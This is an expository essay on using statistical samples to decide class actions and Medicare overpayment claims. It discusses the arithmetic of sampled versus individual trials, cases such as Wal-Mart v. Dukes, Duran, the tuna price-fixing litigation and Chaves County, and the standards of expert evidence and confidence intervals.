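Suppose there are 1,000 claims, half worth $90,000 and half worth $110,000. I define a claim's worth as the average award if many juries heard the same case. Any one jury is equally likely to award $50,000 too much or too little. If the court tries every claim, every award will be wrong by $50,000.

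Now suppose the court tries ten random claims and gives the other 990 claimants the average. The standard error of that average is about $16,000. Each untried claim also differs from the true average by $10,000. Squaring these two errors, adding them and taking the square root gives a typical error of about $19,000, which is smaller than the typical error if each of the 990 claims had gone to trial.

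The result reverses if half of the claims are worth $20,000 and half $180,000. The typical error is still $50,000 with separate trials, but is now about $85,000 with sampling. For sampling to help, the claims must differ less than juries differ about the same claim. Let C be the standard deviation of the claims' true values, J the standard deviation of different juries' awards for one claim, and n the number of cases tried. The average squared error is J² with separate trials and C² + (C² + J²)/n with sampling. Sampling is more accurate when C² is less than J² × (n − 1)/(n + 1). With ten trials and juries that vary by $50,000, C must be below about $45,000.

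Even when that condition holds, sampling gives a less accurate total than trying every case. In the first example, the claims are worth $100 million. Over 1,000 trials, the juries' errors would mostly cancel out, leaving the total off by about $1.6 million, whereas a total extrapolated from ten trials would typically be off by $16 million. Sampling could still be more accurate if the ten verdicts were much more reliable than the thousand would have been, perhaps because the lawyers had time to prepare.

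A court would also struggle to check the condition. Verdicts in a sample vary because the claims differ and because the juries differ, and one verdict per case doesn't show how much of the variation comes from each. To find out, the court would have to try the same case before several juries. *Sampling for Individual Damages in Class Action Litigation* proposes a threshold for how alike damages claims must be before a court admits a sample as evidence of what each person is owed. Similarity is the right criterion, even for a reader who would set the threshold elsewhere.

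Cheng has two other arguments, which Allan Erbsen describes in a review for the online law journal Jotwell. One is that a jury hearing several cases can compare them, which should make wild awards less common. The other is that letting each side pick its most extreme cases may be a quick way to find the middle. This works if the values of the claims are symmetrical. If they are spread evenly between zero and $200,000, for example, the best and worst cases average about $100,000, which is correct. But in the lopsided group above, hand-picking produced an average nearly four times too high. Erbsen notes that Cheng acknowledges his predictions can fail when claims vary too much or are lopsided.

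### The people who never get a hearing

Saks and Blanck go further than Cheng, arguing that well-run sampling offers better justice than courts have managed in any kind of case. They say it seems inferior only because lawyers judge due process by the traditional two-party trial. Bone disagrees, concluding that sampling sacrifices significant accuracy, though this may be worthwhile in some situations. The example above suggests that neither view is right for every group of claims.

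Others defend sampling as a way to treat people equally. Abramowicz summarizes Alexandra Lahav's 2012 article as arguing that the Supreme Court has stressed litigants' liberty in class actions, while statistical adjudication would serve equality of outcomes. Two people with identical $110,000 claims might win $60,000 and $160,000 from different juries, whereas under sampling they would receive the same amount. This is an advantage when the claims are alike, but people with claims of $20,000 and $180,000 would also receive the same amount, which is hard to defend as equal treatment.

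Under the objection that Bone calls process-oriented, a party has a right to take part in the decision of his own case, even if taking part does not make the result more accurate. A larger sample helps only the people it adds, because everyone left out still gets no hearing. All 2,298 asbestos plaintiffs agreed to Parker's plan, but Bone questions how much their consent meant when the alternative was a wait that many of them might not have survived.

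For the same reason, the objection is weaker when courts can't offer everyone a trial. Bone treats the problem as one of rationing scarce court time. The 448 people who died before getting a separate trial gained little from their right to one. Defendants are in a different position because they take part in every sampled trial. According to Saks and Blanck, the defendants in *Cimino* insisted on individual trials as part of a strategy to avoid liability.

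The defendants still had a serious argument, because under Texas law an asbestos company owed a person nothing until that person proved that its product had harmed him. An accurate total does not prove that, even if, as Fletcher assumed, a defendant should not mind who gets the money when the total is right. A legislature could instead make companies pay for the harm they do to a group, and Garwood thought judges should leave that reform to legislators.

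### Sampled evidence and sampled judgments

Abramowicz thinks the Supreme Court has largely ruled out deciding thousands of claims by trying a few. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Court rejected what it called "Trial by Formula," and no justice wrote in defense of statistical adjudication. *Tyson Foods* later allowed evidence from a sample, but only because a jury could use it to resolve each worker's claim. It did not allow a court to try some workers' cases and enter judgment in the rest.

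An expert averaging the minutes of 30 workers and a judge averaging the verdicts of 30 workers can use the same arithmetic. But with a timing study, the jury decides everyone's claim, and the employer can challenge the study before that jury. In *Cimino*, juries decided what 160 people should get, and a judge calculated the awards for the rest.

*Hilao* falls in between, because the jury set the total for the whole class and was free to reject the statistics. But a claimant suing alone could hardly have used the depositions of 137 other people to prove that soldiers had tortured him. The sampling plan would therefore probably fail the test in *Tyson Foods*.

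Several scholars have looked for a way around the Court's objections. According to Abramowicz, Jay Tidmarsh would have judges use statistics to set awards that are only presumptive, and Peter Salib's *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* (2022) proposes replacing conventional statistical models with AI models. A model that used each claimant's own evidence could predict a different award for each person, which would address the complaint that everyone gets the average. But it would still predict a verdict that no jury had reached, and its predictions could be badly wrong for claimants unlike those in its training cases. Abramowicz doubts that any of these proposals will succeed, because he thinks the justices dislike the basic idea and would not be won over by a better method.

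He proposes that claimants voluntarily pool their claims, perhaps in a partnership or trust. The pool would sue as a single plaintiff, present evidence about a random sample of its claims, and divide any winnings as its members had agreed. People with strong claims could bargain for larger shares. The case would then resemble the dispute over Nixon's papers, in which one owner faced one buyer and only the total mattered. This divides the money much better than an average does. It is less clear that it would satisfy a court like the one in *Cimino*, because a claim that requires proof of what made a particular person ill still requires that proof after it is pooled.

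## What happens when the members of the group differ?

The members of any group differ somehow, so courts have to decide which differences matter. The asbestos plan failed because the manufacturers' responsibility could vary from one plaintiff to the next. The Storm Lake workers won together even though some of them changed into and out of their work gear much faster than others. In a suit on behalf of about 1.5 million women, five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court thought the women differed so much that their claims had no question in common.

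### 1.5 million women and 3,400 stores

In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes et al* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court case, three women sued on behalf of a class of current and former employees under Title VII, the federal law against job discrimination. Wal-Mart's written policy forbade sex discrimination, but local managers had broad discretion over pay and promotions. The women argued that a strong corporate culture let bias into those decisions everywhere, and that every woman in the company had therefore suffered from the same practice.

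The plaintiffs had a good deal of evidence that something was wrong. Women held 70% of the hourly jobs in the stores but only 33% of management jobs. They earned less than men in every region, and the gap widened over time even between men and women who had started in the same job at the same time. The statistician Richard Drogin compared the number of women promoted in each region with the percentage of women among the hourly workers, and concluded that only discrimination could explain the shortfall. A labor economist found that Wal-Mart promoted a lower percentage of women than its competitors did. About 120 women also gave sworn accounts of discrimination.

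Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, held that this did not establish commonality, because no single answer would settle a central issue in all their claims "in one stroke." Under Title VII, the central issue is why the employer made a particular decision, and these women were suing over millions of decisions by thousands of managers. Without "some glue" holding the reasons together, Scalia wrote, no trial could establish why every woman's manager had passed her over.

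Regional statistics could not show that the disparity was common to all the stores. Wal-Mart's regions had 80 to 85 stores each. Suppose that in a region of 80 equally large stores, women get their fair share of promotions at 64 stores and half their fair share at the other 16. Across the region, they get 90% of their fair share. The figure would be the same if every store fell 10% short. An analyst with enough promotions to study could be very confident that the regional gap was real and still not know whether women at a particular store faced one.

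Scalia thought that even proof of a gap at all 3,400 stores would not be enough. One manager might have relied on test scores that happened to favor men, another might have discriminated on purpose, and a third might have had few women applying. Proving that one manager broke the law would not prove anything about the other two. The plaintiffs hoped that William Bielby, a sociologist, would connect the decisions by showing that Wal-Mart's culture made it vulnerable to bias, but he conceded that he could not say whether stereotypes affected 0.5% or 95% of its employment decisions.

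Scalia pointed out that the 120 accounts amounted to one for every 12,500 class members, concerned about 235 stores, and included none from 14 states. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a race discrimination case, the government had offered about 40 accounts for a class of some 334 people, or one for every eight. This ratio is a poor measure of the evidence, because a random sample of 120 is almost as informative about a group of 1.5 million as about a group of 15,000. The size of Nixon's archive hardly mattered for the same reason. The accounts were weak evidence because they came from women who had a complaint to report rather than from a random sample, so they reveal little about how often the other women had one. Even a random sample would have shown only how widespread discrimination was, and the plaintiffs also had to show that the cases had a common source.

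Justice Ginsburg and three colleagues dissented on this point. They argued that leaving pay and promotions to a nearly all-male group of managers using subjective criteria was itself a Wal-Mart practice, and that whether it discriminated was a question common to everyone subject to it. This is a strong argument, since the majority agreed that a single common question is enough. Answering that question might have justified an order to change the practice, but a court still would not have known which women had lost money because of it, and the justices did not disagree about the money.

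### What the Court meant by "Trial by Formula"

The court of appeals had suggested calculating back pay as in *Hilao*, by deciding a random sample of claims and extrapolating to the rest. Suppose 60 of 100 sampled women had valid claims, worth an average of $10,000. Wal-Mart would then owe $6 million (600 × $10,000) for every 1,000 women outside the sample, without anyone determining which of those women had valid claims.

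Wal-Mart could have defended itself in the sampled cases, and the court of appeals thought this was enough, because the sample would show roughly what share of the claims was invalid. All nine justices rejected the plan, which Scalia called "Trial by Formula." Under Title VII, a court cannot award back pay to someone the employer turned down for any reason other than discrimination. The formula would have kept Wal-Mart from raising that defense in any case outside the sample, and a procedural rule cannot take away a substantive right. The Court also held that claims for individual back pay did not belong in the type of class action the women had chosen, which is meant for a single order that helps the whole class at once.

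The Court kept the two-stage procedure from *Teamsters*, in which statistics have an important role, although the phrase "Trial by Formula" is sometimes taken as a rejection of statistics. At the first stage, plaintiffs can use statistics to help prove that discrimination was the company's normal practice. If they succeed, the court presumes that each member of the class was a victim, and the employer may then try to show that it had a lawful reason for treating a particular person as it did. "Trial by Formula" would have replaced the second stage with a percentage.

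### Twenty-one loan officers

In *Duran v. U.S. Bank National Assn* (2014), the California Supreme Court reviewed a formula that a trial judge had used. The bank's business banking officers sold loans and other products to small companies. The bank paid them no overtime because it considered them outside salespeople, whom California law exempts from overtime if they spend more than half their working time selling away from the employer's premises. The employer has to prove that the exemption applies. An officer who spent 60% of the day visiting customers might therefore have no claim, while a colleague who spent 40% could be owed years of overtime. The bank had no records of where the officers worked or for how long.

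The judge had a clerk draw 20 names from a class that ended up with 260 members, and added the two named plaintiffs. Twenty-one of the 22 testified, and all said they usually spent most of their work time in the office. The judge concluded that the bank had misclassified everyone in the class. Drogin, this time working for the loan officers, calculated that the witnesses had averaged 11.87 hours of overtime a week. Extrapolating from that average, the judge awarded about $9 million. Interest raised the total to about $15 million, or more than $57,000 a person.

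By the time the case reached the California Supreme Court, even the officers' lawyers accepted that the judgment had to be overturned, and the court found fault with almost every step.

The judge had picked a sample of 20 without knowing how much the officers differed. Statisticians usually run a small pilot study to measure this before choosing a sample size. In *Bell v. Farmers Insurance Exchange*, an earlier California overtime case, the two sides' experts started with 50 depositions and calculated from them that 286 would give a margin of error of one hour a week. They eventually took 295. There was also less to prove by sampling in *Bell*, because a court had already ruled that every worker in the class was entitled to overtime. If the 21 witnesses in *Duran* varied about as much as the whole class did, reducing the margin of error to 10% of the estimate would have taken roughly 150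 witnesses out of 260. A pilot study could have shown the judge that sampling would not save much time.

The sample also stopped being random soon after the clerk drew it. The judge removed one man because his duties were unusual, although other officers might have had similar duties. Another ignored a subpoena, but the judge still let him share in the award. After the drawing, the judge gave everyone a second chance to leave the class. Four of the 20 people in the sample left, compared with five of the 250 or so outside it. If the nine departures had been random, four or more would have come from the sample only about once in 450 times. Two of the four said the plaintiffs' lawyers had urged them to leave.

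The two named plaintiffs had not been chosen at random either, because the lawyers had picked them to replace four earlier ones, all of whom testified that they spent most of their time outside the office. Counting those four, the judge had refused or lost the testimony of ten people who might have helped the bank.

The estimate also had a margin of error of 5.14 hours either way at 95% confidence, or 43.3%, so the true average could have been anywhere from about 6.7 to 17 hours a week. Applying that percentage to the award before interest gives a range of about $5.1 million to $12.8 million. This range allows only for chance, not for the ways the sample had become biased. The judge thought other evidence made the estimate reliable, including a telephone survey that had produced an even higher figure. But he had excluded the survey from the trial and refused to let the bank investigate how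 it was done, so the California Supreme Court would not let him rely on it.

The judge ignored the margin of error in the finding that all 260 officers had valid claims, although it was smaller. If 13% of the class had been exempt, a random sample of 21 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. Drogin therefore testified that the sample supported a finding that at least 87% of the class had valid claims, not 100%. The bank's expert, who counted only the 19 randomly chosen witnesses, calculated that as many as 36 people might have been exempt. At $57,000 each, they would have received more than $2 million that the bank did not owe.

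### The evidence the bank could not use

The bank had sworn statements from 75 class members who said they typically spent more than half their time on sales outside the office. If all 75 were exempt, the chance that a truly random sample of 21 would include none of them was less than one in a thousand. Something had to be wrong with the sample, the statements or the testimony. The statements may well have been unreliable. The plaintiffs said the bank's lawyers had coerced some of the signers, and some witnesses in the sample had signed statements that contradicted their testimony. The judge could have heard this evidence and disbelieved it, but instead refused to consider anything about the work habits of officers outside the sample.

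The California Supreme Court treated that refusal as a central error. A larger and properly random sample would not have cured it. If the plaintiffs rely on a statistical model, the employer must have a chance to discredit the model or to show that it owes less because some of the workers were exempt. The court did not say, however, that an employer may litigate its defense separately against every worker.

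The court left open whether a sample can ever prove that an employer misclassified workers who did not testify, but it said there must be "some glue that binds class members together apart from statistical evidence." A companywide rule that kept everyone at a desk would qualify, and so would standard duties that nobody could do elsewhere. But at U.S. Bank, the officers decided when and where to work, and the bank cared only about their sales.

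Justice Liu, who agreed with the result, thought the officers might still have something in common. Under California law, the ultimate issue is what the job realistically requires, and the hours people actually spend outside the office are evidence of that. The trial judge had found that officers couldn't complete a loan without substantial work in the office. If this was true for all of them, differences in their schedules would matter much less. Liu also suggested ways to handle differences that do matter, such as drawing several samples, removing a subgroup from the class or holding short hearings for a few unusual officers. His approach makes sense because the court examines how the members differ before it rules out treating them as a group.

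### One model for all the tuna buyers

A price-fixing conspiracy is a more obvious common cause than a corporate culture. According to Public Citizen's *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative v. Bumble Bee Foods*, the three companies that dominate US tuna canning admitted to such a conspiracy, and a federal trial court certified three classes of buyers based on their experts' statistical models. The companies appealed, arguing that the classes included buyers the conspiracy had not harmed.

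The experts used regression, a method of estimating how one quantity depends on others. In a price-fixing case, an economist can use it to separate the effect of the conspiracy from the effects of costs and demand, and so estimate what buyers would have paid without the conspiracy. Nordby explains in *The Sea of Tuna Decisions* that the expert for the direct customers pooled the data from all three companies in one model. The companies replied that 28% of those customers had not been injured.

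An example shows why pooling was controversial. Suppose conspirators overcharge 72 of 100 equally large buyers by 10% and the other 28 by nothing. The average overcharge is 7.2%, the same as if all 100 had paid 7.2% too much. A separate model for each buyer might reveal the difference, but if a buyer made only a few purchases, its estimate might be too imprecise to detect a real overcharge of 10%. Failing to detect an overcharge for 28% of buyers therefore does not show that they paid a fair price.

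In 2021 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the classes. The majority required proof that "all (or nearly all)" the members had been injured, according to Haug Partners' *En Banc 9th Circuit Puts Packaged Tuna Antitrust Classes Back*. A larger panel of the court reinstated the classes in April 2022, with Judge Sandra Ikuta writing for the majority. She had dissented when the Ninth Circuit approved the Wal-Mart class, and Scalia had quoted her warning that regional disparities do not prove disparities at individual stores.

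Ikuta's opinion in *Olean* limits what a judge decides when certifying a class. According to Winston & Strawn's *Ninth Circuit Serves Up a Decision in Big Tuna Case*, the judge asks whether the evidence is capable of answering the common question for the whole class. The jury decides whether it is persuasive. The court could therefore accept the pooled model for certification without finding that its estimate was right. Hausfeld's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Class Can Be Certified* confirms that the trial court did not first have to determine the exact percentage of buyers who had escaped harm.

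The pooled model had much the same weakness as the regional statistics in *Wal-Mart*, since an average can hide a large group that the wrongdoing did not affect. But the women at Wal-Mart were using their averages partly to prove that a common cause existed, while the tuna buyers had an admitted conspiracy and needed the model to show its effect on prices. Sellers who control most of a market can plausibly raise prices for nearly everyone in it, though a supermarket chain with enough bargaining power might still have avoided the increase. The conspiracy therefore did not prove that every buyer had paid more, but it gave a jury a reason, apart from the average, to think that buyers' experiences were connected.

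### How many unharmed members are too many?

Other appeals courts have been less tolerant. Morrison Foerster's *Predominance Inquiry in Antitrust Cases* (2022) cites a 2018 First Circuit decision that rejected a class in which 10% of the members were uninjured, and a 2013 D.C. Circuit decision that rejected one in which 12% were. In a 2020 case, an appeals court vacated a class certification because the trial judge had not resolved the experts' dispute over whether up to a third of the class was uninjured. The Ninth Circuit would leave much of such disputes to the jury.

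The *Olean* majority set no maximum percentage of unharmed class members. A class may include more than a trivial number of them, provided that sorting them out does not outweigh the questions all members share. The dissent warned of a "tidal wave of monstrously oversized classes." In *Olean Wholesale Grocery Cooperative, Inc. v. Bumble Bee Foods LLC*, Goldberg (2023) agrees with the majority's reliance on the broad wording of the class-action rule and on its purpose of making litigation efficient. A fixed limit would also be hard to apply in a case like this one, where the experts disagreed about the percentage.

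The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review *Olean* in November 2022, but later took up the issue in *Laboratory Corporation of America Holdings v. Davis*. Blind patients had sued Labcorp, a medical testing company, over check-in kiosks that they said discriminated against them. Labcorp objected that the proposed class included people who had never tried to use a kiosk, according to Orrick's *Supreme Court Declines to Resolve Circuit Split on Certifying Classes* (2025). An average would not have resolved this objection, because a person who never tried to use a kiosk has a different claim, if any, from someone who tried to check in and could not.

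According to the National Law Review, one lawyer told the justices at oral argument that a court would need a workable way, set out at the start, to keep uninjured people from collecting damages. The patients' lawyer replied that excluding such people from the class could hurt defendants too. A company that wins a class action wants the judgment to bind everyone, and it would lose that protection if a class member could sue again in state court by arguing that she was never injured enough to belong in the federal case.

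On June 5, 2025, the Court dismissed the case without deciding the question. Howe explains in *Justices dismiss dispute over class-certification standards* that the trial judge had approved two different definitions of the class at different times. The patients argued that Labcorp had appealed the wrong order. Only Justice Kavanaugh dissented. According to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Dismisses Cert Petition On Uninjured Class Members As Improvidently Granted* (2025), he would have held that federal courts may not certify a damages class that includes uninjured members.

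The dismissal left the appeals courts divided, so a judge in California might certify a class that a judge in Boston would reject. In *Healy v. Milliman* (2026), the Ninth Circuit became stricter about when a class must produce evidence of injury, but it did not restore the rule that nearly every member must have been harmed.

### When a difference is fatal

The size of the difference does not explain these results well. The Storm Lake workers' times could differ by several minutes a day without ruling out the use of a sample, because the workers shared a pay policy and their time records eventually let a court identify those who had worked more than 40 hours. In *Duran*, an exempt loan officer might have spent just an hour or two more a week outside the office than a nonexempt one, but only the nonexempt officer had a claim. The trial judge had no way to tell them apart because he had refused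 to look at anyone outside the sample.

A difference between members defeats a class action when it could change whether a particular member has a valid claim and the court has no fair and manageable way to find out whose claims it affects. Courts are much more forgiving if the difference changes only the amount of damages, and they are also more forgiving if the exceptions are easy to identify. For example, a class in which 28% of the members were unharmed might be manageable if a company's invoices showed who they were, while 5% could be a serious problem if the only way to find them was to question everyone.

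The people in the sample must also be linked to everyone else by something other than the sample, such as a pay policy, a conspiracy or a job that people can do in only one place. The women at Wal-Mart had evidence of a pattern but could not convince the Supreme Court's majority that it had the same cause in every store. A larger sample of the same kind would only have measured the pattern more precisely.

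## How good must a sample be, and who bears the remaining doubt?

Workers who share a pay policy may be similar enough to sample, but someone still has to draw the sample properly, and even a good one leaves some doubt about the total. US judges have no checklist for assessing samples, so they apply a general rule about expert witnesses and depend on statisticians for most of the detail.

### Getting a sample past the judge

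To testify about a sample in federal court, an expert must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023). The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable methods, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

Under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, judges deciding whether a method is reliable can ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested it, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it produces errors, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Random sampling does well on all of these. Kaye and Stern note that most statistical methods used in litigation are textbook methods, so experts usually go wrong by applying a good method badly or using one that doesn't suit the question.

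In 2021, a federal court in Ohio excluded an estimate that a data breach had cost credit card companies more than $76 million. The estimate came from the bootstrap, a standard technique that gauges uncertainty by repeatedly resampling existing data. The court found the sample small and unrepresentative. Resampling it thousands of times could not add the kinds of losses it had missed.

Since December 1, 2023, Rule 702 has stated that the party offering an expert must show the court that the testimony "more likely than not" meets the rule's requirements. According to JD Supra's *Clarifying the District Court's "Gatekeeping" Responsibility*, this did not change the substance of the rule. The Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules* explains that courts had widely misapplied the standard, and that *Daubert* mentions it only in a footnote. Some judges had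 been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data. Under the amended wording, a judge should exclude a sample if the evidence for and against its soundness is evenly balanced.

The amendment also changed the last requirement. The expert's opinion must now reflect a reliable application of the method, whereas before, the expert had to have applied the method reliably. The change matters when a careful expert overclaims, for instance by telling a jury that a sample like the one in *Duran* proves every worker's claim.

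A party can also lose because nobody has shown that its plan would work. Kaye and Stern mention an Arizona appeals court that approved of random sampling in principle for 40,000 consolidated cases but found that the record did not show that the proposed plan was adequate.

### What the Reference Manual asks of a sample

Kaye and Stern's chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* is the closest thing judges have to a common guide. They write that a good survey defines an appropriate population, selects people by chance, gets most of them to respond, and measures them accurately. A survey that falls short may still be useful, but whoever relies on it needs a further argument for doing so.

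Sampling frames are often flawed because someone used whatever cases were at hand. In a lawsuit over mortgage-backed securities, the sample overrepresented loans backing the securities that the parties had already picked for litigation. The court called this a "clear example of selection bias." Pollsters in trademark cases sometimes interview shoppers at a mall, which leaves out buyers who shop elsewhere and lets the interviewers decide whom to approach.

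Nonresponse can bias a sample even when the sampling frame is good. Kaye and Stern want every survey to report its nonresponse rate, and they warn against assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents just because the two groups match in age and sex. For example, the people who answer a survey about unpaid overtime may be those with the most to complain about, whatever their age or sex.

The law does not always require good statistics. In a 1984 case, only 30% of recipients had returned a questionnaire used to find potential jurors. The Seventh Circuit held that the clerk did not have to follow up with the rest, because Congress had not been concerned with "anything so esoteric as nonresponse bias." The ruling was about what one statute required of court clerks, and an expert who relied on a 30% response rate to prove a fact would have to justify it more fully.

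### Why there is no minimum size

To estimate a proportion to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, an expert needs a sample of at most 385 items, however large the population is. The standard formula gives about 278 items for a population of 1,000 (28%) and about 370 for a population of 10,000 (less than 4%). Lawyers sometimes argue that a sample must include a certain percentage of the population, but Brain, Doyle and Doles (2025) write in *Statistical sampling in 'Big Data' litigation* that such arguments are often misplaced.

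A fixed sample size would be no better, because the right size depends on how much error the case can tolerate and how much the items differ. Kaye and Stern calculate that an estimate to within three percentage points could take 1,067 items. They also note that population size does matter when estimating a total. An error of five percentage points amounts to $250,000 across 10,000 claims of $500 each, but $25 million across a million such claims.

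A margin of error of five percentage points is also too wide for something that happens 1% of the time. For events that rare, it is more useful to measure the error relative to the rate itself. This issue was behind the sample-size order in *Concord v. Anthropic*, a copyright case about a chatbot.

Kaye and Stern have seen samples in court cases ranging from five items to 1.7 million. They think a random sample of fewer than two or three dozen is rarely sensible, but warn that very large samples become hard to manage, which can introduce other kinds of error. Brain and colleagues, who work for a litigation consultancy, add that when measurement is cheap, the other side's expert can draw a second sample and check whether the result holds. A court may learn more from that than from an argument about whether the first sample was big enough.

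### What 95% confidence leaves out

Courts have often misunderstood confidence levels, and experts have sometimes contributed to the misunderstanding. In *Hilao*, the claimants' statistician testified that with 137 claims there was a "95% statistical probability" that the percentage of valid claims in the sample would apply to all the claims. Kaye and Stern reply that no such probability exists. An expert can compute a 95% interval from a sample of almost any size, so the court needed to know how wide the interval was.

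The trial court in *Cimino* made a different mistake: it thought a match at the 99% confidence level was more impressive than a match at 95%. An expert there had said the sampled asbestos cases were representative because the population's characteristics fell within 99% confidence intervals computed from the samples. Such a match is weaker evidence than one at 95%, because a 99% interval is wider and therefore easier to fall inside. If 40% of 50 sampled plaintiffs were smokers, the 95% interval would run from about 26% to 54% and the 99% interval from about 22% to 58%. A population in which 56% smoked would match only at the 99% level.

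In simulations that Kaye and Stern cite, an average of about 83% of the results from repeated studies fell inside the first study's 95% confidence interval. Another common error is to expect 95% of them to fall there. Schachtman Law's *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* notes that Kaye and Stern trace some of the confusion to another chapter in the manual's previous edition, which courts had quoted.

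The 95% and the civil standard of proof measure different things, and a judge who compares them may wrongly conclude that the plaintiff has done far more than necessary. Suppose auditors test 1,000 clinics, of which 10 are overbilling. The test clears 95% of the honest clinics and wrongly flags the other 5%, which is about 50. It also flags all 10 that are overbilling, so only about one in six flagged clinics is overbilling. To know how likely it is that a particular clinic overbilled, a court also needs to know how common overbilling is and what other evidence there is against that clinic.

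A plaintiff can win without 95% confidence. Suppose a study finds that women at a company earn $10 a week less than comparable men, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from $22 less to $2 more. A scientist might call this inconclusive, but a jury that also heard a manager admit to paying women less could reasonably find it more likely than not that the company discriminated. The standard of proof applies to all the evidence together, including things a confidence interval does not measure, such as whether a witness is lying.

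### Medicare demands the low end

The standard of proof also does not determine which amount within an interval a defendant should pay. Courts often award the midpoint, as the trial judge in *Duran* did despite a 43% margin of error. The clearest alternative rule comes from Medicare, the federal health insurance program.

Medicare pays too many claims to examine each one closely, so its contractors audit some providers afterwards. These contractors follow a manual from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program. Under CMS's *Updates of Chapters 4 and 8 in Publication (Pub.) 100-08* (2023), a contractor should in most situations demand the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval for the overpayment. If the contractor repeated the audit many times, this limit would fall below the true overpayment about 90% of the time. CMS explains that this favors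 the provider financially and lets the government recover a reasonable amount without a very precise estimate. A contractor may demand the midpoint if the estimate is highly precise and there are sound statistical reasons for doing so.

Suppose a clinic submitted 10,000 claims and Medicare paid $500 on each. A contractor reviews a random sample of 100 and finds that Medicare should have paid nothing on 12 of them.

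1. The best estimate is that 12% of the claims were improper. That is 1,200 claims, or $600,000.
2. The standard error of the percentage is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about 3.25 percentage points.
3. The lower limit of a one-sided 90% interval is 1.28 standard errors below the estimate: 12 − (1.28 × 3.25), or about 7.8%.
4. The contractor therefore demands about $392,000.

The government gives up about $208,000 because its sample was small. If the contractor had reviewed 400 claims and again found 12% improper, the lower limit would have been about 9.9% and the demand about $496,000. The extra $104,000 is nearly $350 for each additional claim, so the contractor has a good reason to review more claims if each review costs less than that. It is sensible for the government to bear this loss because the contractor chooses the sample size and the provider has no say in it.

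The lower limit accounts only for sampling error. If the reviewers misread a coverage rule and wrongly reject half of the 12 claims, the entire interval will be too high. Contractors must also treat a sampled claim as improper if the provider does not produce the records they request. As in *Mt. Clemens*, the party that should have the records bears the doubt when they are missing.

CMS sets no minimum sample size and tells contractors to consider their own resources when choosing one. In a case before the Fifth Circuit (2020), a contractor had reviewed 40 claims out of more than 12,000. That may be enough if nearly all the claims are bad. If only a few are, the confidence interval will be wide, but using its lower limit will at least keep some of the uncertainty from inflating the repayment demand.

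### The provider's right to fight back

A federal statute limits when contractors can use extrapolation, and CMS (2023) tells them to use it when they have found a sustained or high level of payment error, or after attempts to educate the provider have failed. Evidence of such error can include the provider's history, employees' allegations or an error rate well above that of similar providers. The government therefore has some reason to suspect a problem before it draws the sample.

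The leading case is *Chaves County Home Health Service, Inc. v. Sullivan*, a 1991 D.C. Circuit decision by Chief Judge Mikva. Medicare had audited three home health agencies, sampling 200 of more than 1,000 claims from Chaves County, 200 of more than 2,000 from an Albuquerque agency, and 320 of more than 10,000 from one in Bayonne. It initially demanded about $47,000, $138,000 and more than $1.5 million, respectively. The agencies argued that the law entitled them to a decision on each claim, and that they could hardly appeal without knowing which claims Medicare had denied.

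Mikva answered that Medicare still decided each claim individually before paying it, and that the sampling was an additional step. The statute neither authorized nor forbade the practice, so the court accepted the government's reading as permissible. It mattered that a provider could contest the denial of any sampled claim, which would lower the projected total if successful, and could also challenge the statistical validity of the sample and the extrapolation.

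The three agencies complained about the small samples but had never challenged the statistics when they had the chance. The complaint was also weak. If the two sets of claims varied equally, Bayonne's sample of about 3% would have given a more precise estimate than Chaves County's of up to 20%, because it contained more claims.

A provider can reduce the demand substantially by winning on a single claim. If the imaginary clinic persuades a judge that one of the 12 rejected claims was proper, the estimate falls by $50,000 and the demand by about $42,000. A provider can also bring its own statistician. HHS, the federal health department that includes CMS, describes an appeal over ambulance services in which an administrative judge devoted one hearing entirely to expert testimony about the sampling and extrapolation.

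To make that challenge, the provider has to know what the contractor did. CMS requires contractors to disclose the population, the sampling frame, the method of selection, the sampling error and the result for each claim. They must also keep enough documentation, including any random numbers, for someone else to recreate the sample. But a departure from the manual won't necessarily win the provider's case, because CMS guidance of this kind generally lacks the force of law.

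These challenges can be hard to win. *Court Decision Overpayment Determination Statistical Sampling* (Werfel, 2017) describes how Medicare reviewed 40 claims, involving 22 patients, from Maxmed, a home health agency. Medicare rejected all but one of the claims as medically unnecessary and demanded $773,967 by extrapolating from the sample. An administrative judge threw out the extrapolation, but the Medicare Appeals Council restored it. Maxmed objected that the contractor had not documented its random numbers and that the claims in a valid sample had to be independent of one another.

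On the second objection, CMS is right that similar claims do not invalidate a random sample. Two claims for the same patient may well share the same defect, but choosing one does not make the contractor more likely to choose another like it. The Fifth Circuit upheld the extrapolation in *Maxmed Healthcare, Incorporated v. Thomas Price*, in an opinion by Judge Jones. Jones had been more skeptical of sampling in *Chevron*, but Maxmed, unlike the Houston residents in that case, had taken part in the whole proceeding and was the only party that would have to pay.

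The appeals are also slow. The Fifth Circuit noted in another case that they take about five years on average, although the statutory deadlines add up to about one. In that case, Medicare demanded $12 million from Palm Valley, a home health provider, after extrapolating to more than 10,000 claims, according to McGuireWoods. If a provider does get a sample thrown out, the contractor may be able to correct the errors or draw a new sample. The imaginary clinic would then owe only $6,000 for the 12 sampled claims, but it might soon face another audit.

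### Can a sample prove fraud?

A clinic can be overpaid through an honest mistake, but the False Claims Act targets people who knowingly submit false claims to the government. It makes them pay up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Recoveries under the act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, more than double the previous year's total, according to Brattle's *The True Driver Behind the FY25 False Claims Recoveries* (2026). Brattle, a consultancy that supplied experts in some of the cases it discusses, notes that extrapolation is one reason damages in health care cases can grow quickly.

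Courts have generally let the government use samples to calculate damages. The slides *FCA Litigation Leveraging Statistical Sampling* quote a 2013 Maryland decision stating that courts have "routinely endorsed" sampling to calculate Medicare and Medicaid overpayments when reviewing every claim is impractical. Courts disagree about whether a sample can also prove liability, meaning that the claims outside the sample were false.

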